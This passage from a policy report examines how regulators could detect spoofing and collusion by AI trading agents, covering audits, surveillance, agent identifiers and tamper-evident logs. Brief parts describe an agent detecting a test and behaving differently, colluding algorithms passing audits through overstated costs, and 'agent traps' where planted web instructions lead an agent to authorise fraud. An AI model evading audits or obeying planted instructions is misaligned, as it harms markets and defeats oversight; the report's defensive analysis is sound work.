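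Another approach is to estimate how much a spoofer could expect to gain from each order. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) does this for a crypto exchange, using a neural network that accounts for the order's size and its distance from the best price. By this measure, 31% of large orders placed between 4 and 7 December 2024 could have spoofed the market. An honest investor's large order can offer the same opportunity as a fake one, so the figure does not show how many of these orders were spoofs.

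Graph methods link accounts that act together. The blockchain studies did this by following trades and funding between wallets, but similar behaviour can also link accounts. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the firms that assemble Ethereum's blocks and bid to have them used. It removed the part of each bid that public information could explain, then measured how closely the remainders moved together for each pair of bidders.

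The researchers took their labels from two independent lists of which operator ran which bidding identity. With a cut-off correlation of 0.80, the method found 95.8% of the pairs that shared an operator and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the others. A randomly chosen same-operator pair had a higher correlation than a randomly chosen other pair about 95% of the time. That last figure could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to 99%, because the 24 same-operator pairs came from only six operators. The lists also covered only half of the bidders, so some apparent false alarms may be pairs whose shared operator nobody has identified.

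### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a regulator monitors 1,000,000 account-days, each covering one account's trading on one day, and 100 of them involve manipulation. A detector catches 99% of the manipulative account-days and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 100 is correct.

In general, if a share p of account-days is manipulative, and the detector flags a share d of those and a share f of the honest ones, then:

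share of alerts that are real = p · d / [p · d + (1 − p) · f]

The share of honest account-days that the detector flags matters much more than the share of manipulation it catches:

| Honest account-days flagged | False alerts | Real alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 9% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

Raising the detection rate from 99% to 100% would add just one real alert. Checking all the alerts in the first row would take about 2,500 hours at 15 minutes each. A broker that closed accounts based on an alert alone would penalise about 100 honest account-days for every manipulative one.

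The same arithmetic applies to linked accounts. A market with 40 bidders has 780 possible pairs of bidders. If 24 of those pairs share an operator, a detector with the accuracy that Xu and colleagues measured would find 23 of them and wrongly flag about 41 other pairs.

Repeated misconduct is easier to find. Over 250 trading days, the detector in the example would flag a typical honest account two or three times by chance, but would flag an account that manipulated prices on 50 days about 50 times. Counting alerts helps only if false alarms are random, and a dealer that constantly revises its quotes could trigger the same false alarm every day. On a blockchain exchange, a manipulator can use a new wallet for each scheme, so alerts never accumulate against one wallet.

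### Prices that barely move

Screens for collusion flag prices or bids that vary less than they should. Competitors' prices normally change with their costs and demand. But cartel members have reason to keep prices steady, because they have to coordinate each change and one member may mistake another's change for cheating.

A common measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average. Suppose five firms independently bid $90, $96, $100, $105 and $109 for a contract. The average is $100 and the coefficient is about 6.7%. If they agree that one will win at $118 while the rest bid $119, $120, $121 and $122, the coefficient falls to 1.2%. An investigator can calculate this without knowing the firms' costs.

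Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) report in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* that electricity regulators routinely use screens of this kind. In public procurement, researchers have also trained machine-learning classifiers on bids from past cartel cases, and some of these classifiers worked in countries other than the one the training data came from. But the training labels come from cartels that were caught, and cartels that avoided detection may have behaved differently.

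Screens may be less reliable for AI traders. In Tran and Yu's experiments, some language-model traders placed nearly the same orders whatever the market conditions, for reasons unrelated to punishing cheats. Collusion could also occur without unusually similar prices. In one experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, groups of sellers that mixed two AI models were compared with groups that used only one. The mixed groups had more varied asking prices for the first third of the session but made slightly more profit on average. The uncertainty ranges for profit overlapped, so the difference may be due to chance.

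### The regret audit

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, proposed a test that comes closer to what makes collusion harmful. An auditor uses the data from a seller's own pricing algorithm to check whether it repeatedly passed up profitable price changes. The profit it passed up is its regret:

R = max over σ of (1/T) · Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)], where u_t(p) = (p − c) · x_t(p)

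Here, T is the number of rounds, p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and c is its cost per unit. x_t(p) is the amount it would have sold at price p in that round, and u_t(p) is the profit it would have made. σ is a replacement rule, such as "whenever the price was $10, charge $9 instead". The auditor looks for the rule that would have raised average profit the most.

Suppose a seller with a cost of $4 per unit sells 50 units a day at $10, for a profit of $300. At $9 it would have sold 80 units and made $400. If it always charges $10, its regret is $100 a day.

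The formula holds rivals' prices fixed in each round, so it leaves out the price war that a cut would start. A colluding seller may have a good reason to stay at $10 to avoid that war, but the formula still counts the profit the seller passed up as regret. The auditor therefore does not need to find a message or an agreement.

The same idea would apply to the two speculators in the earlier example, who each make $125 by holding back. Either could have made about $141 by trading more while the other held back, so each has a regret of about $16. But Hartline and colleagues designed their test for sellers who post prices. An auditor of share traders would also need to estimate what each trader knew about the share's value.

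The test allows a different replacement for each price because a seller may have useful private information. In one example, a seller can recognise customers who are willing to pay little. It charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, the same high price as its rival. No single price for all customers would have earned it more, so it would pass a simpler test. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so its regret in this test is positive.

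### What the auditor needs

For each round, the auditor needs the price the seller charged, the amount it sold, and the probability its algorithm assigned to each possible price. The auditor also needs a plausible range for the seller's costs. The test does not require the algorithm's code or any data from competitors.

The auditor can use the probabilities to estimate what would have happened at other prices. If the algorithm randomly charges $9 in 5% of rounds, those rounds are a fair sample of demand at that price, and the auditor can multiply the sales in them by 20 to estimate total sales if it had charged $9 in every round. The original test required an algorithm to use every possible price with some probability. Hartline and colleagues showed how to add this experimentation to a good algorithm with little loss of profit.

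Sellers have ordinary reasons to avoid some prices, such as a preference for $2.99 over $3.00. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, therefore dropped the requirement. For a price the seller never used, the auditor now assumes the highest regret that the data allow. If the seller in the example sold 80 units at $9 and never tried $9.50, it could have sold at most 80 at that price. The auditor assumes it would have sold all 80, for a profit of $440, and raises the seller's regret from $100 to $140. The seller must therefore collect enough evidence to clear itself.

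Both versions need a lot of data. Hartline and colleagues consider the test best suited to online markets with very frequent transactions, so it would probably suit an agent that trades all day on an exchange much better than one that buys a dataset twice a week.

### Collusion that passes, and mistakes that fail

A colluding seller can pass the audit if the auditor overestimates the seller's costs. The seller in the example has a true cost of $4 and should have charged $9. If its cost were $8, it would make $100 at a price of $10 and only $80 at $9, so its regret would be zero. At any cost above about $7.33, $10 is the better price.

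Colluding sellers can pass an audit even if nobody lies about costs. In a 2025 simulation, Hartline and colleagues had two Q-learning sellers compete for a million rounds. The sellers usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, compared with 0.50 and 0.55 in the most profitable competitive outcome. At one seller's true cost of 0.1, the estimated regret was about 0.012 a round, twice the example threshold of 0.006. If the auditor allowed costs up to 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003 and the seller passed. An auditor would therefore need to investigate what costs are reasonable in that market. Colluding sellers can also pass by ignoring information that would have led them to charge less.

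Some algorithms fail the audit without colluding in the usual sense. Dou and colleagues' over-pruned programs gave up on large orders after a few unlucky losses. A comparable pricing algorithm would miss profitable price changes and so have high regret, even though it did not punish anybody. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) presents this breadth as useful because regulators could identify both algorithms that make statistical mistakes and those that learn collusive strategies such as tit-for-tat. The distinction may not matter much to a regulator that wants lower prices, but a court that requires an agreement or intent would need more evidence than a failed audit.

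### Many copies of one model

An AI trader may leave no emails or private notes like those in the spoofing cases, and a language model's written reasoning is uncertain evidence. Agrawal and colleagues used another AI model to score how strongly the sellers' written reasoning suggested coordination. Sellers who could not exchange messages still showed some cooperative tendencies in their reasoning, although their prices were mostly competitive.

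Agents can also act alike because they run on the same model. Xu and colleagues tested 20 language models from 19 developers in a simulated auction, giving each model three different sets of instructions. The agents did not communicate. After removing the variation in bids that the features of each order could explain, the researchers found an average correlation of 0.053 between bids from two agents with the same model and essentially none between bids from agents with different models.

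With a correlation of 0.053, one agent's unexplained bidding would predict only about 0.3% of the variation in another's. The correlation also differed widely between developers and disappeared at higher "temperature" settings, which make a model's choices more random. But a stronger correlation could cost a seller money even if every bidder looked competitive on its own. If two bidders each bid a random amount between $0 and $1 and the seller receives the higher bid, the seller gets 67 cents on average when the bids are independent, but only 50 cents when they are identical.

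Xu and colleagues prove that a test of one bidder's history cannot distinguish some forms of this conduct from honest bidding, however much data the tester has. The regret audit can also miss this conduct in markets where honest bids contain a lot of unexplained variation. An investigator has to compare bidders with each other.

That comparison is difficult because honest bidders can behave alike too. In the Ethereum data, a screen that wrongly flagged no more than 5% of pairs would have to ignore correlations below a threshold of about 0.50 to 0.81, depending on which pairs the researchers removed as probably sharing an operator or equipment. Even the lowest threshold is more than nine times the average correlation between agents with the same language model, and collecting more data barely lowered it. The screen would first flag five pairs of identities that bid almost identically and rarely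 outbid each other. Each pair belonged to a single operator, which is lawful in that market.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators count independent decision-makers instead of trying to identify conspiracies. They measured how often each identity held the highest bid and calculated the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squared shares. Treating the 40 identities as separate bidders gave an index of 0.066, about the same as in a market with 15 equal bidders. Grouping them by their 23 known operators raised it to 0.228, similar to a market with four to five equal bidders. Regulators could apply the same method to agents that share a model, if they knew which model each agent used.

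Retraining also makes misconduct harder to detect from behaviour. If a provider updates a model overnight, thousands of agents may trade differently the next morning. An anomaly detector would then flag many of them at once, or would have to learn a new baseline that might include misconduct. Evidence about the old version may also reveal little about the new one.

### Questioning the algorithm

Investigators can return an algorithm to an earlier state, change one fact and observe what it does, which they can't do with a person. Tran and Yu's audit does this by forcing one agent to cheat.

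Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026), in *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, propose querying a pair of pricing algorithms more systematically. In their main simulations, two sellers choose among 15 prices and remember only the last pair of prices, so there are 225 possible situations. The auditor records the price each algorithm would set in every situation, then draws an arrow from that situation to the one those prices would produce.

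Competitive algorithms tend to return directly to their usual prices from most situations, while colluding ones often pass through a punishment first, so many of their paths run through the same low-price situation. Eschenbaum and Meylahn count the paths that pass through the situation that the most paths share. Across 1,800 pairs of Q-learning programs, this count correlated at 0.67 with the profit index of collusion from the earlier section. Unlike the index, the count can be calculated without knowing the competitive and cartel profits.

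The method selects cases for closer investigation. It has no general cut-off, and a busy point in the graph may have an innocent cause. It also misses collusion in which any cheating ends cooperation permanently, because no path leads back to the high price. Such arrangements are common in theory, but the learning programs rarely produced them.

The auditor also has to test each algorithm with the partner it was trained with. When the researchers paired strongly colluding programs with partners from other training runs, the average index fell from 0.65 to 0.14. An investigator who obtained one firm's algorithm and tested it against a substitute rival could therefore see competition where the original pair had colluded.

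Larger systems are much harder to test. Two sellers with 100 possible prices each and a memory of three rounds can face a trillion different situations. Hartline and colleagues argue that testers can never cover more than a small part of what a deployed algorithm may encounter. They also cite the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars met emissions limits in official tests but not on the road. A language-model agent might similarly detect a test from its wording and behave differently. If the firm has since retrained the agent, the investigator needs a saved copy of the version that traded.

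### What the CFTC is building

US futures exchanges do much of the surveillance of their own markets. FIA (2024), a trade association for the futures industry, lists automated trade surveillance among the existing rules for exchanges that AI may affect. FIA also reported that the CFTC's chairman, Michael Selig, has called exchanges the "first line of defence" and the CFTC the second.

The CFTC only recently replaced its 1990s surveillance system. In August 2025 it announced that it was adopting Nasdaq's market surveillance software (Markets Media, *CFTC Enhances Surveillance with Nasdaq Technology*, 2025). In April 2026 Selig said the agency also planned to use AI to monitor trading and review registration applications (PYMNTS, *CFTC Deploys AI Tools to Modernize Market Surveillance*).

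It is unclear how much of this AI is already in use. Selig told a House committee that month that the agency was using AI and other surveillance tools that it was "building out". Its recently updated inventory listed only three uses of AI, according to FedScoop's *AI helping downsized CFTC run smoother than ever, chairman claims*. When asked for details, Selig mentioned staff access to Microsoft's office software. In October he still described the surveillance AI as under construction, according to Law360's *CFTC's Selig Says Agency Is Building AI To Police Markets*. The CFTC does not appear to have published any measure of the AI's accuracy.

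The agency also has fewer people to investigate the software's alerts. At the end of 2025 it had 21% fewer staff than its average over the previous ten years, according to NPR's *As crypto and prediction markets expand, their regulator shrinks* (2026). It brought nearly 80% fewer enforcement actions in 2025 than its annual average for the previous decade. Selig says technology has made the agency more efficient. Software can rank alerts and discard obvious mistakes, but people still have to request records, interview traders and bring cases. More alerts would not help much if the agency lacked the staff for those steps.

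### Rewarding an agent that confesses

Authorities have often uncovered cartels by persuading a member to confess. A leniency programme gives immunity to the first firm to confess, so each member worries that another will do so first. Idowu and colleagues recount that the truck maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing a European cartel.

They propose a similar scheme for AI agents. A platform would give immunity to the first agent that abandoned a collusive pattern and handed over its records, and smaller benefits to agents that reported later. It could also run dedicated whistleblower agents that are rewarded for exposing collusion. The platform could reduce the rewards of agents that break the rules, restrict their tools or exclude them. In one simulation that Idowu and colleagues describe, a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average almost eliminated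 collusion between Q-learning platforms.

Leniency depends on somebody knowing that they have something to confess. Language-model agents that discuss prices in messages might qualify, but a Q-learning program whose punishing behaviour is left over from early training has no agreement to report. Rewarding agents for each report could also teach them to describe ordinary price matching as collusion.

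Exclusion is hard to enforce because developers can copy an agent or change it slightly with almost no effort. Idowu and colleagues give the example of a developer who replaces a sanctioned "Model A" with a "Model A.1" whose parameters differ by 1%, and point out that no accepted standard determines whether this is a new agent. Sanctions on the principal would be harder to escape, provided someone can identify the principal.

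Whistleblower programmes for people may be more useful in the near term. An engineer who trained a trading agent may know that it punishes rivals, or that it passed an audit only because the firm overstated its costs. EU countries must already protect people who report breaches of EU law, and some US financial regulators pay informants a share of the fines.

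## What would an agent identifier and an agent log prove?

Surveillance can link accounts that behave alike, but it cannot show who owns them, which model they run or what instructions their owners gave. An agent identifier (a label on an agent's actions that others can check) could supply some of these facts, and an agent log (a record of the agent's instructions, inputs and actions) could supply others. Together they would make misconduct much easier to trace and somewhat easier to prove, but only in markets where someone can refuse orders that lack them.

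### Tags that share markets already use

European investment firms have had to identify their trading algorithms to regulators since January 2018. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017) states that people or algorithms that make investment decisions "may be responsible for market abuse".

When a firm reports a trade, field 57 of the report identifies the person or algorithm that decided to buy or sell. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm that decided how to execute the trade, for example by choosing the venue. The firm invents a label for each algorithm and must never reuse it for another. If several people or algorithms share the execution decision, the firm names the one with primary responsibility. The firm sends the report to its national regulator, and the public never sees it.

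These fields would rarely identify a customer's own AI agent. Field 57 covers only decisions made inside the firm, either for itself or for a client who has given it control of a portfolio. Suppose a customer's agent decides to buy 500 shares and the broker's software chooses the exchange. The broker leaves field 57 empty and names its own routing software in field 59. If the customer or the agent also chose the exchange, the broker enters the default value "NORE" there instead, according to guidelines reproduced by the legal information service Better Regulation (2016). Either way, the regulator gets the customer's name and date of birth but no sign that an AI agent made the decision.

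The labels also mean little outside the firm that invented them. Two firms that use the same supplier's model will report it under different labels, so a regulator cannot count how many traders depend on that model. Firms can mislabel orders by accident, too. Interactive Brokers lets users of its programming interface choose a default algorithm label, which it applies to any order without one. A firm that ran three algorithms and forgot to label their orders could report them all as one.

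There is little public evidence that these labels have helped an investigation. The *Final Report on the Call for Evidence* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's markets authority, lists fields that regulators could stop prioritising. Fields 57 and 59 are not on the list, but this proves little because the list covers only optional fields. A decision by Britain's FCA (2026) is slightly better evidence. The FCA will let trading venues stop naming the individuals behind decisions in the reports they file for certain members, partly because collecting personal data may deter foreign firms. Venues must still identify algorithms. The FCA may have kept the algorithm labels because it values them, or because they contain no personal data.

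The FCA will also replace "NORE" with a new value, "DEAU", when a firm gives a client direct electronic access to a market. A regulator will then know that the client sent the order directly, but not which program chose it.

Trade reports omit cancelled orders, which are the main evidence of spoofing. High-frequency trading firms must keep separate records of their orders. The FCA's *Content and format of order records* requires those records to identify the person or algorithm behind the investment decision.

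India's market regulator, SEBI (2025), made a framework for retail customers' trading algorithms compulsory for all brokers from 1 April 2026. Each strategy must be registered with a stock exchange and have a unique identifier, according to Lokmat Times. The trading platform StrykeX says the identifier must appear on every order the algorithm places, changes or cancels. An exchange can therefore see when one strategy places nine orders and cancels them all. The framework is too new to have produced much evidence of its value.

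Hong Kong labels the customer instead of the algorithm. Since March 2023, brokers have given each customer a number and attached it to the customer's share orders, while the exchange operator keeps the matching names in a central repository. Before then, the SFC, Hong Kong's market regulator, could see only which broker had sent an order and had to ask the broker who the investor was (SFC, 2021). The system will also cover futures and options from the second quarter of 2028, according to the SFC's *Investor Identification Regime for the exchange traded derivatives market* (2026).

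The SFC says the system has significantly improved its ability to detect suspicious trading in real time (Finance Magnates, 2024). Its requests to brokers for trading and account records also fell by 37%, from 7,308 in 2021–22 (Mondo Visione) to 4,627 in 2023–24. A fall would be expected if the SFC no longer had to ask brokers for names, but it had also decided to concentrate on high-impact cases, which alone could have reduced the number of requests.

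| Tag | What it identifies | Who can read it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fields 57 and 59 | The person or algorithm inside a firm that chose the investment or its execution | National regulators | A customer's own agent |
| India's algorithm identifier | A registered trading strategy | Brokers and exchanges | Which model runs it, and what its owner told it |
| Hong Kong's client number | The customer behind an order | The broker, the exchange operator and the SFC | Whether a person or a program made the decision |

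### Model, instance, principal and authority

An AI agent has no single identity to report. The model is the trained system that a developer releases, and thousands of customers may use the same one. An instance is one running copy, with its own instructions and memory. Each agent also has a principal, and its authority is what the principal has allowed it to do. An identifier could cover any of these, and each would help an investigator in a different way:

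| Part | Example | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version 4.2 | Whether other suspicious accounts run the same software |
| Instance | Copy 7, started at 9:31 a.m. on 3 March | Which log and saved memory to examine |
| Principal | Fund F | Whom to question |
| Authority | Shares only, up to $10,000 per order, until 31 December | Whether the agent exceeded its permission |

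In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving each instance of an AI system its own identifier. They compare this to aircraft identification, where an ID can single out one Boeing 747 and also lead to information about others of the same type. An agent's identifier would similarly lead to facts such as the system's safety certificates, and would help an investigator work out whom to contact after an incident. Chan and colleagues consider identifiers most justified where AI systems can have a large impact, such as in financial transactions.

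A name that an agent gives itself proves very little. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an assistant that makes 17 copies of itself and consults other companies' agents to speed up a home internet connection. Three months later, the FBI tells the owner that the home network has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. An agent calling itself a particular build of Claude approved one of the steps, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist.

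Arbel and colleagues distinguish between "thin" identity, which ties each action to a human principal, and "thick" identity, which identifies each agent as a separate, lasting unit with coherent goals. They say the proposal by Chan and colleagues could provide only thin identity. Thin identity would be enough for most market cases today, because courts impose fines and bans on people and companies. Thick identity would matter if the law also penalised the agents themselves, for instance through registered companies that agents run.

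*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that before entering a market for AI agents, each agent must have a unique cryptographic identifier. The identifier would be recorded in a central directory and tied to the verified legal identity of the agent's owner. The same rule would cover agents that other agents help to create.

### One signed order, from principal to venue

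*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (Tobin South and colleagues, 2025) describes how an agent could prove whom it acts for. The design has one credential for the user, one for the agent, and one in which the user grants the agent limited powers. These credentials rely on digital signatures, which a signer produces with a private key and anyone can check with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone changes even one character of the signed message.

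Here is how this could work for a share order, with invented details:

1. A bank verifies Fund F's legal identity and signs a credential that links the fund to its public key.
2. The fund signs a permission for the agent's own key, allowing it to trade shares only, up to $10,000 per order, until 31 December.
3. The agent decides to buy 500 shares at $10.02, a total of $5,010. It adds the time and a number that it will never use again, then signs the order.
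4. The venue checks all three signatures, the dates and the limit. It also checks that the fund has not withdrawn the permission and that the number is new, so that nobody can copy the order and send it twice.
5. The venue accepts the order and stores the credentials with it.

If the agent tried to buy 1,200 shares, the order would be worth $12,024 and the venue would reject it. If an accepted trade later looked suspicious, an investigator could show that somebody with the agent's key had placed it and that Fund F had authorised that key. The fund could deny responsibility for the order only by arguing that someone had stolen or misused a key.

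The signatures don't prove which model was running, because the key would still work if the fund switched to a different one. To prove that, the company that hosts the model could sign each output, or a secure chip could sign a summary of the software it had loaded. Even then, the same model might trade very differently with different instructions.

A single venue also cannot enforce a limit that depends on trades elsewhere. Suppose the fund allows the agent to spend $10,000 a day in total, and the agent sends an $8,000 order to each of two venues. Each order is within the limit, but together they total $16,000. A broker that handled both orders could stop the second one. Similarly, Cerisano's brokers noticed his alleged spoofing when he placed both kinds of order in one account.

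A permission also doesn't always capture what the principal wanted. Ruppert warns that agents may act beyond a user's "actual or intended scope and authority". A signed permission establishes only the actual scope. South and colleagues propose translating plain-language instructions into precise access rules, but those rules can leave out much of what the user meant. A customer who writes "invest my savings cautiously" might get a limit of $10,000 per order but no rule against putting everything into one obscure share.

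### Which parts already exist

The design by South and colleagues extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, widely used systems that let people log in to one website with an account from another. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation offers a digitally signed version of the legal entity identifier (LEI), the 20-character code that identifies a company in financial reports. A company can use the signed version to prove who may act on its behalf. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard introduced schemes that help shops recognise approved shopping agents. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST started an initiative on standards for AI agents, and its cybersecurity centre proposed a project on how to identify and authorise them.

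According to Mao and colleagues, the Machine Payments Protocol, from the payments company Stripe and the blockchain Tempo, was already running in early 2026, but the Agent Payments Protocol, a framework for authenticated payments between agents, had no widely adopted implementation. The ERC-8004 registries give agents public numbers but link those numbers to wallets instead of legal names.

Most of this work concerns purchases, so stock exchanges would have to adapt it and use a common format. If each exchange chose its own format, regulators would again have to match labels between firms, a problem that the Consolidated Audit Trail took more than a decade to solve for ordinary orders.

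### What an agent log must contain

A signed order shows who authorised a trade but not what led to it. To reconstruct the decision, an investigator would need a log that includes at least:

- the principal's instructions and permissions, with every change
- the model version, its settings and the operator's standing instructions
- the prices, messages and web pages that the agent read
- every tool call and response, including orders the agent later cancelled
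- any human approval or override
- the time of each event and the venue's own number for each order

The order number matters because several companies may hold parts of the record. A broker has the orders, while the company that runs the model may have the prompts and the data the agent read. An investigator can match the two sets of records if both include the order number.

Firms also have to keep the log long enough for investigators to use it. EU firms must keep transaction records for five years. ESMA intends to shorten the normal period for correcting old trade reports from five years to three, but would keep the five-year rule for records. Five years may be too short for a long scheme. The SEC filed its complaint against Cerisano more than five years after the alleged spoofing began. By then, a firm could have deleted an agent log from the first weeks unless investigators had already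 asked for it.

### How chained entries expose an alteration

Anyone who runs a misbehaving agent has a reason to edit its log. Tomašev and colleagues propose keeping logs in an append-only ledger that hashes and chains the entries. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on both the new entry and the previous fingerprint:

h(n) = H(h(n − 1), entry n)

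A toy version of H multiplies the previous fingerprint by 31, adds a number from the new entry and keeps the last three digits. The chain starts from zero. Suppose a principal limits an agent to 300 shares, the agent orders 500, and somebody later changes the recorded limit to 500 to make the order look authorised.

| Entry | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint after the change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Principal sets the limit | 300 | 500 |
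| 2. Agent reads an offer of $10.02 | 31 × 300 + 1,002 = 10,302, so 302 | 31 × 500 + 1,002 = 16,502, so 502 |
| 3. Agent orders 500 shares | 31 × 302 + 500 = 9,862, so 862 | 31 × 502 + 500 = 16,062, so 062 |

Changing the first entry changes every fingerprint after it. In the toy version, a forger could easily find another entry that produced the same three digits. A real hash function such as SHA-256 has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share one.

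An operator who controls the whole log could change an entry and recalculate every fingerprint, so somebody else has to hold a copy of a fingerprint. If the agent included 862 in its signed order, the venue would have that number, and the altered log would not match it. With a real hash function and some random text in each entry, the venue would learn nothing about the agent's strategy from the fingerprint.

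Chaining log entries exposes later changes to them, but not entries that were false when written or never made. If the principal gives an instruction by telephone and nobody records it, chaining will not reveal the omission.

### Why a complete log may still not explain a trade

Suppose an agent displays nine orders to sell a share, buys the same share through another broker and then cancels the sell orders. Its log is complete, and the agent's written explanation is "adjusting exposure". The agent may have changed its mind about selling, or it may have learned that this sequence lowers the price it pays. The log would contain the same orders in both cases, and the explanation could not show which was true.

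The cause may also lie in the agent's training, months before the log begins. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that a poorly designed reward could lead an agent to make decisions that hurt investors or markets. An investigator who read only the trading log would not see that reward.

With a saved copy of the model, the investigator could use the log to run a replay test like those in the previous section, repeating it many times because a model's choices are partly random. Suppose the agent displays the sell orders in 80 of 100 replays when it is also trying to buy, but in only 5 of 100 when it is not. That would be good evidence that the sell orders were there to help it buy, but a court would still have to decide whether any person intended to mislead the market.

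The log could help answer that question too, because it includes what the principal wrote. A principal who told an agent to keep two brokers from linking the principal's accounts would leave evidence much like Wang's notes, although Wang apparently used ordinary trading software. An agent log may be better evidence of a person's intent than of the agent's reasoning.

### Anonymous to traders, traceable by a court

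Cryptography can hide a trader's name from other traders while still letting the authorities recover it, which would be enough privacy for an honest pension fund. In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, an agent can prove that it holds a secret key without revealing it.

In a small version, every result is the remainder after division by 23. The agent's secret is 7. Its public key is 13, because 2⁷ is 128, which leaves a remainder of 13.

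1. The agent picks a random number, 4, and sends the venue 2⁴, which is 16.
2. The venue replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. The agent calculates 4 + 3 × 7 = 25. The remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps, so it can subtract 22 and send 3.
4. The venue calculates 2³, which is 8, and 16 × 13³, which also leaves a remainder of 8. The two results match, so it accepts the proof.

The random 4 hides the secret 7. An impostor could pass by guessing the challenge in advance. The chance of guessing correctly is one in 11 here, but real systems use numbers so large that a guess would almost certainly fail.

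The same approach works for longer statements. An agent could prove that a recognised bank has verified its principal and that the agent's permission covers the order, without revealing the principal's name. It could also attach the name in encrypted form and prove that this is the name the bank verified. The venue could check the proof but not decrypt the name.

The system can split the decryption key so that no single official can open envelopes at will. Suppose the key is 42. The designer picks the line y = 42 + 5x and gives the court its value at x = 1 (47), the regulator its value at x = 2 (52) and an independent body its value at x = 3 (57). Any two of them can combine their shares to work out the line and recover 42, but one share alone is consistent with any key. To identify a trader, the regulator would need the agreement of either the court or the independent body.

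If every order carried a fresh proof, however, nobody could connect a spoofer's fake orders at one broker with the real ones at another. A regulator would have to open many honest traders' envelopes to find the match. The system therefore needs a code that stays the same across venues. The agent could calculate this code by hashing the date with a secret number belonging to its principal. Surveillance staff could then link all of a principal's orders on the same day without knowing the principal's name.

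A daily code would expose both halves of a scheme like Cerisano's, but it would hide the fact that alerts on different days concerned the same trader. A permanent code would show this, but it would also give anyone who obtained the data a trader's lifelong trading history. A code that changed every month might be a reasonable compromise. Any version would require every bank to derive a principal's secret number from the same official record. Otherwise, one owner could collect several numbers.

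### Borrowed, stolen and hijacked credentials

An identifier can be genuine and still lead to the wrong person. In pump-and-dump schemes involving small companies, FINRA has seen suspected nominee accounts, whose holders act for someone else, pass shares to foreign omnibus accounts. It has also seen criminals take over customers' accounts and use them to buy the promoted shares. Agent credentials could be misused in the same ways.

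A lent credential still gives investigators somebody to question, and that person may reveal who borrowed it. The risk of theft is smaller if a permission expires within hours and the private key never leaves a secure chip. Neither safeguard stops a principal from lending someone the chip and the password.

An attacker can also misuse an agent without taking its key. Tomašev and colleagues describe "agent traps", in which an attacker plants instructions on a web page or in a shared database. An agent that reads them may trust them and authorise a fraudulent transaction. Every signature would be valid, and the order might be within the agent's limits. An investigator with only the identifier would blame the principal, but one who also had the log could find the planted text among the agent's inputs.

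### Venues that do not ask

Tomašev and colleagues would keep their agent market separate from real-world financial systems, with controls on everything that goes in or out. The operator of such a market can refuse entry to an unidentified agent, but nobody can do this across all existing markets. A manipulator could trade instead on a blockchain exchange, where any wallet can trade.

Honest traders would probably be the first to adopt voluntary identifiers. Tomašev and colleagues make a similar point about safety checks, which could put careful agents at a disadvantage by making them slower and more expensive. Arbel and colleagues argue that voluntary adoption of their own scheme would not be enough and that the law should require the scheme.

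In Europe, an investment firm may not carry out a reportable trade for a company that is eligible for a legal entity identifier (LEI) until the company provides one. The rule works because investment firms need a licence and can lose it. Lawmakers could impose a similar duty on brokers and centralised crypto exchanges that accept orders from agents.

Such a rule would not cover trades on a blockchain exchange. For those trades, investigators would still have to trace the money to a company that checks identities, after the harm had occurred.

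### Cost and the danger of a central register

Transaction reporting in Britain costs the industry £493 million a year, and the FCA (2026) expects its changes to reduce this to about £385 million. Those figures cover the whole regime, and algorithm labels are only a small part of it. But a new reporting system costs a small firm more per trade, because it cannot spread the cost over millions of trades as a large bank can.

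India asks less of slow programs. The trading app Sahi tells customers whose own programs place fewer than ten orders a second to check that their access key works only from a fixed internet address. This requirement is easy to meet, but speed is a poor measure of risk. Cerisano's 38 alleged orders on 10 January 2025 averaged one every 17 seconds. An agent could do the same in a thinly traded share and stay far below the Indian threshold. It would be safer to cover slow agents too and have the broker add the label, since the broker already knows the customer.

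The cost of keeping logs depends mostly on how much text they include. If each of the almost 30 million daily uses that Robinhood reported left a 10-kilobyte record, five years of logs would fill about 550 terabytes. At $20 per terabyte a month, storage would cost roughly 7 cents per customer account each month. If each record also held 400 kilobytes of text that the agent had read, storage would cost about $3. Storing each web page or message only once would reduce that cost considerably.

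Privacy is a harder problem. The South China Morning Post reported that Hong Kong postponed its system because some brokers needed more time to get clients' consent to use their personal data. A central register of agents and their owners would be a valuable target for thieves, and a government could use it to look up its critics.

One reply is to keep names out of the register, as the US audit trail now largely does. Britain's FCA plans to ask firms for the names of individual decision-makers when it needs them. Sealed identities would go further by requiring two institutions to agree before anyone could read a name. None of these measures would satisfy people who fear their own government, because the government may be able to pressure both institutions.

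Sealed identities also carry a risk that ordinary records do not. If agents published their envelopes on a blockchain and the decryption key leaked ten years later, anyone could read every name, and nobody could withdraw the data. Venues should therefore store the envelopes privately and delete them when the legal retention period ends.

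## Who is legally responsible for an AI agent's trade?

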